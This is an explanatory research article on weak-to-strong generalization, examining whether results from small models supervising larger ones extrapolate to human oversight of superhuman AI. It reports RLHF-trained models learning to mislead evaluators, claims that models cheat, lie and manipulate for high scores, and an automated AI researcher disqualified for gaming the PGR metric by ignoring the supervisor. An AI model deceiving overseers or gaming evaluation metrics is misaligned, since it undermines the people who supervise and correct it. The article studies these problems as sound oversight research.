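# Extrapolating weak-to-strong results to the supervision of superhuman models

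## The question and the measurements behind it

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to outperform the less capable model whose answers it trains on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), seeking a way to use existing models to study how people could supervise AI systems that surpass them. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system, and the experimenters measure how much the large model outperforms the small one. No such experiment includes the case that matters, in which a human supervises a model better than any human at the task, so whether the measurements apply there is a question of extrapolation.

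### Where human judgement runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to steer language models. People compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The first model is then trained further to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

Training on human ratings depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues describe an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reader could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Training on people's ratings would then reward whatever looked right to them.

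Direct evidence that this already happens is limited. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators to approve wrong answers on QuALITY, a difficult question-answering dataset. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the finding may come from major bugs. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. In their post of the same title, they add that they do not dispute the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, holds that general view strongly. According to the host's summary of his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues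 that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). The problem remains open. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree (reported in Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*).

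### The experiment, step by step

The experimenters begin with a task for which they have the correct answers, called the ground truth. They take a small pretrained model, which has learned only from a large body of general text, and finetune it on some of those answers, meaning they train it further for this one task. This finetuned model is the weak supervisor.

The weak supervisor then answers held-out examples, which it did not train on. All of its answers, including the wrong ones, become the weak labels. The examples are held out because the supervisor could repeat memorized answers on its training examples, and the labels would then overstate its ability.

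The experimenters then finetune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone, without any ground truth. The simplest version, naive finetuning, does not correct for the supervisor's errors. Finally, they finetune the same large pretrained model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues treat as a rough measure of the large model's full capability on the task.

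They ran this procedure on three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics to commonsense reasoning, all recast as two-way classification
- chess puzzles, where the model must produce the best first move
- the reward-modelling data behind ChatGPT, where the model predicts which of two responses a human rater preferred

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that often appears in accounts of this work is a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself, and has GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The supervisor and student were therefore much more alike than a human and an AI system are.

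The design is cheap because it needs no human raters, and it works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key. This helps explain why other researchers kept it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes these steps as the usual pipeline, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still scores its methods the same way.

### The share of the gap recovered

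That score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

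Because PGR is a ratio, one student can be more accurate than another and still have a lower PGR. Burns and colleagues ran a small image-classification experiment in which AlexNet, an early vision network with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. The second student's PGR was lower because the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling was much larger. PGR can therefore fall across a series of students that keep improving. A student with a respectable PGR can also make many mistakes, like the one in the worked case above, which still gets one question in four wrong.

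PGR depends on the task and the training method as well as on the two models. Two researchers working with Anthropic spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small open models from the Qwen series and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had set up to propose and run their own experiments, then reached 0.97 with the same pair. Anyone who extends a PGR curve to larger gaps therefore has to say which training method produced it.

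### Why a student can outdo its teacher

A PGR above zero seems odd because training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including their errors. A student that matched them perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues explain this as elicitation, meaning that the weak labels draw out an ability the large pretrained model already has. If the model can write complicated code, it presumably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels agree with that representation more often than chance, so the student can fit most of them by reporting what it already represents. The supervisor's mistakes follow some other pattern, which may be harder for the student to learn from limited data.

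One of the researchers' measurements fits this well. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on ground truth averaged 72% accuracy, and full finetuning on ground truth averaged 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on ground truth, the probe averaged 78%, so training the model on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from its activations.

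If the gain comes from pretraining, a student with little pretraining should show none. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using pretraining snapshots of two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and preference data on harmlessness and helpfulness. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first fifteen for Pythia, essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones beat it, and the gains then levelled off and fluctuated. How well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from a snapshot predicted the outcome better than pretraining loss did.

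The same paper has a mathematical model of why the gains level off. The truth is a direction in a high-dimensional space, pretraining places the student near it, and training on weak labels then moves the student closer. The bound on its expected squared distance from the truth is a weighted average of the starting distance and a floor, and the weight shifts to the floor as training goes on. The floor is

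7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the step size, G the noise in each step, μ how strongly the training objective pulls towards the truth, and φ the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the left-hand term. They do nothing to the right-hand one, which grows with the square of the bias. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible result for small two-layer networks. Their student starts out knowing a low-dimensional region that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. The weak labels single it out, and the number of examples this takes depends on the size of that region and not on the much larger input space. Here too the supervisor's errors limit how precisely the student can find the feature. Both models are heavily idealized, and a floor in a bound is not a forecast for a frontier system. Still, in both of them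 the student can surpass its supervisor without ever becoming independent of the supervisor's errors.

Elicitation may not fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. Existing theories typically give the student some structural advantage over its teacher, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs one. The paper emphasizes an intermediate number of weak labels. It cites earlier large-scale work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's lead over its teacher, even when the capacity gap was large. If this holds generally, PGR depends on the amount of labelled data as well as the capability gap, and a curve that plots PGR against the gap alone is incomplete.

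### The extrapolation as an argument

To get from these experiments to people supervising superhuman systems, one needs five premises.

1. *The share recovered varies regularly with the capability gap.* Otherwise there is no curve to extend. The gap itself can be a difference in pretraining compute, in accuracy or in Elo (a rating computed from head-to-head results), and a relation that is smooth on one of these scales need not be smooth on another. In the original experiments even the direction of the trend differed between tasks.

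2. *The gap to superhuman systems lies within or near the tested range.* Burns and colleagues assume something like this in their own plan, where the first models able to automate alignment research are only moderately superhuman. They suggest a gap of at most, say, four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. The figure is an illustration, and it requires a place for human beings on a scale made for models. Leike, now at Anthropic, aims at a smaller gap still. Transformer reports that he regards it as a much easier challenge to build a model that matches people at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it.

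3. *The curve keeps its shape there.* Points along a tested range are compatible with many continuations. Burns and colleagues list it as an open question whether scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate performance to scale, can predict generalization error across many orders of magnitude.

4. *The mechanism still works when the student exceeds every available supervisor.* Elicitation needs something to elicit, in a form that weak labels can pick out. In the experiments somebody always held the correct answers, and for many tasks the pretraining text probably contained similar questions with human answers. The original paper itself warns that this may flatter its results.

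5. *The share recovered is what safe supervision needs.* PGR summarizes accuracy on a test set. Two students with the same PGR can make their remaining mistakes in very different places, one on trivial questions and the other on whether a piece of code is dangerous. A reward model also has to withstand another model's training against it, and Burns and colleagues measured only its accuracy and left out the reinforcement-learning step. Their plan assumes that the concepts they elicit are robust enough for such pressure, or can become so, or will not have to face much of it.

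Regularity, range and shape together give a predicted PGR for a gap nobody has tested. That prediction applies to human supervisors if the mechanism persists, and it is useful if PGR is linked to safety.

### Two conclusions from the same data

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), gives two inferences that researchers draw from these measurements. The pessimistic one is that plain human supervision such as RLHF could scale poorly to superhuman models, because naive finetuning left much of the gap unrecovered, most of all on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The optimistic one is that better methods will scale, because fairly simple changes to the training already recovered far more on some tasks.

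Later work has given the optimists more support. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in earlier studies outperformed their weak teachers but did not match training on ground truth. It reports that filtering weak labels by predicted correctness let students match ground-truth training, and sometimes exceed it, in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. However, Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried its automated researchers' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training infrastructure. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial used simple scoring and tested only one idea.

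Both inferences are extrapolations, but the optimistic one depends more heavily on the premises. The pessimistic inference would be wrong if naive finetuning recovered more and more as students grew, as it did on the language benchmarks. But it can still hold if elicitation fails, because a pessimist about RLHF expects a student to merely copy its human supervisors. The optimistic inference needs all five premises to hold for methods that people selected on tasks where they could look up the answer.

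## Three trends within one family of models

The extrapolation depends on PGR varying regularly with the capability gap. Most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments, which Burns and colleagues released as a preprint in December 2023 and presented in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their supervisors used between roughly a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and their largest student was GPT-4 itself. They trained students of many sizes on labels from each supervisor, so they could measure how PGR changed when they varied either model.

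With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing on all three kinds of task. The size of the gain and the direction of the trend both depended heavily on the task.

### Language, chess and human preferences

PGR rose with the size of the student on the 22 language datasets. It stayed above 0.2 even when a very weak supervisor labelled data for a student with many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. The paper's headline figure, about half the gap recovered, is for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. With the smallest supervisor in the study, GPT-4 recovered only about a quarter of the gap.

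The curves show medians over the datasets, and on some datasets larger models eventually do worse even when they train on ground truth. Burns and colleagues replaced the datasets' names with numbers in their charts for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell which datasets these are.

Larger students seem to need very little help to recognize which task they face, which fits a PGR that rises with student size. On a sample of seven datasets, Burns and colleagues put five correctly answered examples into the prompt and did no finetuning. Most models did poorly, but the largest came close to their finetuned counterparts on many of the tasks. When a weak supervisor had labelled the five examples, small students again did badly, while the largest matched or outperformed naively finetuned ones.

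In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew under a given supervisor. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but with the smallest supervisors it was near zero, and student accuracy barely changed with size. PGR fell partly because the ceiling rose, but student accuracy also levelled off, and Burns and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy curves turn down for the largest students.

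The chess result looks even weaker when the students are compared with the same models before finetuning. The pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 Elo or higher, so the models could already suggest moves. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before finetuning. Their PGR could still be positive, because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's score rather than over the student's own starting score.

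On reward modelling, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap (a PGR of about 0.1), and PGR almost never exceeded 0.2 even when the two models were fairly close in compute. PGR did not clearly decline at wider gaps, but the gains are so small that a trend would be hard to see. The published chart of accuracies runs from 60% to 72%, so the whole gap is at most about 12 percentage points, and a tenth of that is roughly one point. Burns and colleagues concluded in the preprint that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, but softened this to "may scale poorly" in the conference version.

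Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question. Training could explain part of it, because the three tasks differed in training method as well as subject matter. Language students made two passes through their data, learned from the supervisor's probabilities, and stopped early when their agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Chess students made five passes, learned from the supervisor's single preferred move, and did not stop early. Reward-modelling students made one pass, also without early stopping. Stopping early limits how far a student copies its supervisor's mistakes, so it may have favoured the language tasks. The effect was probably modest, because this kind of early stopping appears to have added only about 0.05 to median PGR on those tasks, based on the reported figures.

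### Larger students, weaker supervisors and the gap

The gap between student and supervisor can widen because the student is larger or because the supervisor is weaker. These changes may have different effects, so summarizing such results as the effect of "the gap" can be misleading.

Let s be the logarithm of the student's compute and w the logarithm of the supervisor's. The gap is s − w, while PGR is some function F(s, w) of both sizes. PGR depends on the gap alone only if

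F(s + d, w) = F(s, w − d)

for every d, since both changes widen the gap by d.

The language results do not meet this condition. A supervisor with 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's compute and a student with 10⁻³ are two orders of magnitude apart. Enlarging the student to 10⁻¹ or shrinking the supervisor to 10⁻⁷ widens the gap to four orders, but on the language trend the larger student raises PGR and the smaller supervisor lowers it. Whether PGR rises or falls as the gap widens therefore depends on which model changed. On chess both changes lower PGR, so a statement about the gap is less misleading there.

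Human supervision mainly involves a change in the student, because people's unaided ability stays about the same while the models improve. The relevant trend is therefore how PGR changes with student size under a fixed supervisor. The language and chess results have opposite signs on this trend. In both, a given student recovers more of the gap when its supervisor is stronger, but this finding applies more to plans to strengthen the supervisors, for instance by giving people AI assistants that help them judge a model's work.

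The strength of a supervisor is also hard to reduce to one number. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this in a simple setting where the student is a linear model. Write e for the supervisor's error, Pe for the part of it that the student is able to represent, and Qe for the remainder. In the simplest case, with a single supervisor, the mean squared errors are

supervisor: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

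student: A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits Pe in full and filters out Qe. It therefore beats its supervisor only if ‖Qe‖² is greater than A. Two supervisors can have the same total error and divide it differently between the two parts. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two otherwise similar worlds, and the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

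Finetuned language models are not linear, but Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they made artificial labels by flipping correct answers. At the same error rate, the students' results varied widely depending on which answers were flipped. Anyone who plots PGR against supervisor size or accuracy is therefore assuming that supervisors of different strengths make comparable kinds of mistakes. That is plausible within one family of models, but much less obvious when the next supervisor on the curve is a person.

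### How the training method changes the trend

Everything so far concerns naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for holding to its own predictions when they disagree with the weak label. On a two-way question, the full training objective is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

with these terms:

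- f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to a "yes" answer on example x.
- f_w(x) is the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability for the same answer.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction turned into a firm verdict: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target.
- α sets how much the student's verdict counts relative to the weak label.

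Training with this objective is equivalent to training on the blended label (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 while the student leans towards "yes". Naive finetuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.5 the target becomes 0.6, and with α at 0.75 it becomes 0.8. α rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the student at first learns mostly from the supervisor and later relies more on its own predictions.

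With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap even from the smallest supervisors, so the supervisor's size mattered much less. Small students did slightly worse than with naive finetuning, so PGR on the language tasks rose more steeply with student size under the confidence loss.

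Part of that steepness may come from the choice of α, which Burns and colleagues let climb to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for all the others. In the worked case above, this difference moves the target from barely favouring the student's verdict to favouring it strongly. Along the improved curve, the correction therefore gets stronger as the students grow, and only a curve with α held constant could separate the effect of scale from that of α. Burns and colleagues tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the result for GPT-4 was a real test of the method.

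The threshold t also relies on outside information. They had balanced the datasets evenly between "yes" and "no", so they set t to count exactly half of each batch as "yes". This made little difference for most pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few cases. They also note that the balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, which is true of two-way classification but not of writing a long program.

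The low PGR on reward modelling was also partly due to the method. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate responses, without telling it which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. When they also used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4. This is impossible when the correct answers are unknown, so the higher figure is a sign of what better training might achieve and not a result to extrapolate. On chess, passing labels through models of intermediate size raised PGR most for the larger students, where naive finetuning had done worst.

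Anthropic's automated researchers reached their PGR of 0.97 on chat data. With the same two models, their method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on coding. PGR therefore varied more for this single pair of models than it rose across all the original language experiments with naive finetuning.

One disqualified entry from that project shows why these curves are hard to interpret. On the mathematics task, an automated researcher noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model pick that answer. A method can therefore get a high PGR without any supervision if the student already does well on the task. The confidence loss does use the weak labels, but it works by shifting weight from the supervisor to the student. A PGR of 0.8 from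 this method reflects how good the student's own judgement was on those datasets as much as how well a weak supervisor can steer a strong model.

### Tests on other models

Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments exactly, because the smaller GPT-4-family models and the reward-modelling data are private. But several groups have tested some of the findings with other models.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (eight billion) as the student. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to show a difference between the models. Because the models come from different developers, the result also suggests that weak-to-strong gains do not require a supervisor and student from the same family. However, EleutherAI's standard recipe included a confidence term, so this was not purely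 a test of naive finetuning.

The evidence that the confidence loss helped was weak. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. This does not contradict the original finding, because the confidence loss also made little difference in the part of Burns and colleagues' chart where EleutherAI estimated its pair would fall. That estimate relied on a guess at GPT-4's size and the assumption that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On the same assumption, the student had only about 250 times the supervisor's compute. EleutherAI confirmed that the effect exists, but it could not test any trend with size because it used only one pair of models.

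*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used more pairs, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original language tasks. It tested whether the similarity between a supervisor and a student predicts the gain. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, not on accuracy alone. The model sizes are too close together to show much about the effect of scale.

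The clearest decline outside the GPT-4 family comes from image recognition. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained the final layer of a small vision network, AlexNet, for different numbers of steps to produce better and worse supervisors for the same student, whose ceiling was about 74% accuracy. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. Liu and Alahi present the decline as a rough indication of what could happen with superintelligent models, and it led them to replace the single supervisor with several specialists.

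Their experiment used the same student throughout, so it shows how PGR changes as the supervisor gets worse, not as the student improves. The result agrees with what Burns and colleagues reported for worse supervisors in language tasks. The supervisors differed in how long they had trained, not in size, so their mistakes may differ from those of small but fully trained models.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow human preferences, has a similar ambiguity. It reports that improvements are larger when the gap between supervisor and student is smaller, and also when the student is larger. To support the claim about gaps, it keeps a 7B student and replaces a 7B supervisor with a 1.5B one, so this comparison too measures the effect of a weaker supervisor. To support the claim about students, it compares 1.5B supervising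 3B with 3B supervising 7B. Both models are larger in the second pair, so the better supervisor might account for the improvement. Comparing 1.5B supervising 3B with 1.5B supervising 7B would be a cleaner test of student size.

Other researchers have varied both sizes systematically, but in pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained students to match a teacher's predictions of ordinary text, with every model trained on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Larger students still benefited from smaller teachers when tested on unfamiliar text or practical tasks. On text like the training data, results were worse, particularly for larger students, and every smaller teacher made the 8-billion-parameter student worse. The study measures improvement in the student rather than PGR, so its results can't be plotted on the same curve. The same pairs of models produced gains on one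 test and losses on another, so a trend on a single measure may not be general.

The slope may also depend on the number of weak labels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students stopped outperforming smaller teachers once they had trained on enough of the teachers' outputs.

Theory gives a further reason for caution. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses when, in a simplified model, a student's error falls faster than its teacher's as the data grow. If the teacher is tuned as well as possible, the student cannot improve on its rate. If the teacher is badly tuned and its errors come mostly from noise in its training data, a suitably chosen student always can. If the errors come mostly from the teacher's systematic limitations, the student can do so only in some cases. Whether the student improves on the rate therefore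 depends on how well the teacher was tuned, which a chart of model sizes does not show.

### Which trends to rely on

There is good evidence that PGR is positive on two-way language tasks, where this result has appeared in different model families. There is also good evidence that, with the student fixed, better supervisors lead to higher PGR in language, chess and image recognition, and the preference-training results suggest the same. The size of this effect varies, since the confidence loss nearly removed it on many language datasets.

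There is much less evidence for the effect of using a larger student with a fixed supervisor, which is the effect that matters for extrapolating to human supervisors. In a single family of models from 2023, PGR rises with student size on language tasks and falls on chess. On reward modelling, PGR is low and changes too little with student size to show a clear trend. None of the tests on other models described above both isolates this effect and measures it as PGR.

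Premise 1 therefore holds only in a restricted form. A particular task and training method may well produce a regular curve, but a different task or method can change its level, its steepness and, between language and chess, its direction. Extending the language curve to human supervision assumes that judging a superhuman model's work is more like answering questions with two possible answers than like finding the best move in a chess position. The reward-modelling results are the closest existing match to RLHF, and they form a nearly flat line at about 0.1. Careful training can raise that line, but nobody has measured by how much at larger scales.

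## How wide the tested gaps are, and whether results carry across scale

Premise 2 of the extrapolation is that the gap between people and the first superhuman systems lies within the tested range or close to it. To check this, we need to know how wide the gaps in the experiments were, choose a unit for comparing them, and place a human supervisor on the same scale. The optimistic conclusion also requires improved training methods to keep working on larger models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to transfer one such method to a production model in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full study behind Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about nine copies of Claude.

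### What the experiments span

Burns and colleagues covered by far the widest range, seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, with the GPT-4 family. On each task, only the pairing of the smallest supervisor with GPT-4 itself spans all seven. A family with n evenly spaced sizes has n − k pairs that are k steps apart, so fewer pairs test wider gaps. Every wide gap in the study also involves a very weak supervisor, since at gaps of four orders or more the supervisor had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

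Later open studies rarely state the compute gap between their models, but the model sizes allow a rough estimate. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. The compute ratio therefore equals the parameter ratio if both models trained on the same amount of text, and the square of the parameter ratio if the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. The ranges below run from the first estimate to the second.

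| Study | Supervisor and student (parameters) | Compute gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4 family, sizes unpublished | up to 7 |
| EleutherAI | 0.5 billion and 8 billion | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | 1–3 billion and 7–9 billion | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, widest pair | 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 0.7 to 1.3 |
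| Wen and colleagues | 0.5 billion and 4 billion | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The last range may be too low because the two models come from different generations of the Qwen series. The supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base. If the student was trained on 20 times as much text as the supervisor, its training used 160 times the compute, or 2.2 orders of magnitude more. A gap of three orders would require 125 times as much text.

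The open studies test gaps of roughly one to two orders of magnitude between weak and strong models, perhaps a little more. All known results on performance gap recovered (PGR) for gaps of four or more orders of magnitude come from one company's private models.

### The same gap in different units

Raw compute is a poor measure of the gap between models from different families. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also found that some pretrained models with more compute scored lower than smaller ones. The best scores that models reached after further training rose much more consistently with compute, so compute is a better guide to how well a student could do after finetuning than to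 how well it does before.

Accuracy has a different problem, which is that it depends on how hard the test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above or below that point the curve is nearly flat, so even a large difference in capability barely shows. GPT-2 and its predecessor, for instance, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

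On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Suppose a supervisor is as capable as GPT-4, a ceiling model is as capable as GPT-5, and a student is halfway between them at 2.125. The formula gives the following scores on three tests. One is WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark whose difficulty Ho and colleagues fix at 0 and slope at 1. The other two are invented and have a slope of 4.

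| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Accuracy gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83% | 89% | 93% | 10 points | 0.60 |
| Medium test (difficulty 2.1) | 12% | 52% | 90% | 78 points | 0.52 |
| Hard test (difficulty 3.2) | 0.2% | 1.3% | 10% | 10 points | 0.12 |

The three models are the same in every row, but the accuracy gap ranges from 10 to 78 points, and PGR changes too. On the hard test, the student recovers half the capability gap but only about an eighth of the accuracy gap. A PGR curve can therefore rise or fall partly because larger models are on a different part of the test's S-curve, even if the student recovers the same share of the capability gap.

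Elo ratings have a similar S-curve behind them. Under the standard formula, the chance that a player rated R solves a puzzle rated P is

1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400))

The chess results in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments are accuracies over a mixture of puzzles, so nobody can convert them to Elo without knowing the mixture. The paper prints two sample puzzles, one rated 695 and the other 2253. Solvers rated 1800 and 2000 should both solve the easier puzzle more than 99% of the time, but their chances on the harder one are about 7% and 19%. Elo gaps also depend on the game. In a game where luck decides many rounds, even a much better player wins only slightly more often and so gets only a slightly higher rating.

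The gap between two models can also vary by subject, so no single number describes it. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a general capability index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Which model would count as the strong student therefore depends on the task.

### Where a human supervisor would fall

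People have no pretraining compute, so they can't be placed on the compute axis. One could give a person the compute of whichever model matches their score, but that would put the same person at a different point for every task. Burns and colleagues suggest testing human supervision more directly, by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors.

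The answer keys also limit how high the tested gaps can reach. The keys for language and reward modelling rest largely on human judgement, so a student that understood a question better than the people who wrote the key would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Most of the tested gaps therefore lie below human level, or at best end there. Individual people may well score lower than GPT-4 on some of the datasets, because a key that several people have checked can be more accurate than any one of them.

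The limitation is clearest in reward modelling, where a weak model stands in for the human rater and human raters' preferences are the ground truth. The experiment therefore tests the gap between a small model and human judgement, but the gap that matters for superhuman systems extends upward from human judgement. Chess is the main exception, because the answer key gives the best move whether or not a person would have found it. It is also the task where performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as student models got larger.

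So a tested gap can be as wide as the one between humans and superhuman models, even though both the supervisor and the student in the human case would be much more capable. In the GPT-4 family, a gap of four orders of magnitude always pairs a student no larger than GPT-4 with a far smaller supervisor. On the language tasks, PGR depended on the size of each model as well as the gap between them, so matching the width is not enough.

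### Four orders of magnitude, in years

Burns and colleagues' figure of at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute appears in an appendix listing the assumptions behind their alignment plan. They do not derive the figure, and they say that none of the assumptions is necessarily valid by default and that researchers should test them.

Two models with the same architecture and data should have about the same efficiency factor for converting raw compute into effective compute. The factor then cancels out when the two are compared, so the GPT-4 family's seven orders of magnitude of raw compute are also about seven orders of effective compute. Four orders is well below seven, so premise 2 holds on width alone.

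However, the size of a gap in effective compute may depend on the architecture used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Anson Ho discusses what this means for effective compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. The transformer's efficiency advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Naively extending this trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. If the advantage grows with scale like this, two models can be four orders of magnitude apart in effective compute by one baseline and five by another. The evidence for such large factors is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic.

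Taking four orders at face value, one can work out how long the industry needs to cross them. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, the time in years is

T = 4 / log₁₀(c × a)

*Trends in AI*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the raw compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in all. With no gain in efficiency, another 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at the central rate, and between 5.1 and 6.6 years across the interval.

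Efficiency gains are much less certain. A commonly used estimate from 2024 is a factor of 3 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it includes gains from training after pretraining. He warns that the estimates rest on sparse data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross four orders |
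|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 5.7 |
| 2 times | 10 times | 4.0 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.4 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2.4 |
| 50 times | 250 times | 1.7 |

These times assume that the two growth rates are independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that help more at larger scale. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow the efficiency gains, and the crossing would take longer than multiplying the two rates suggests.

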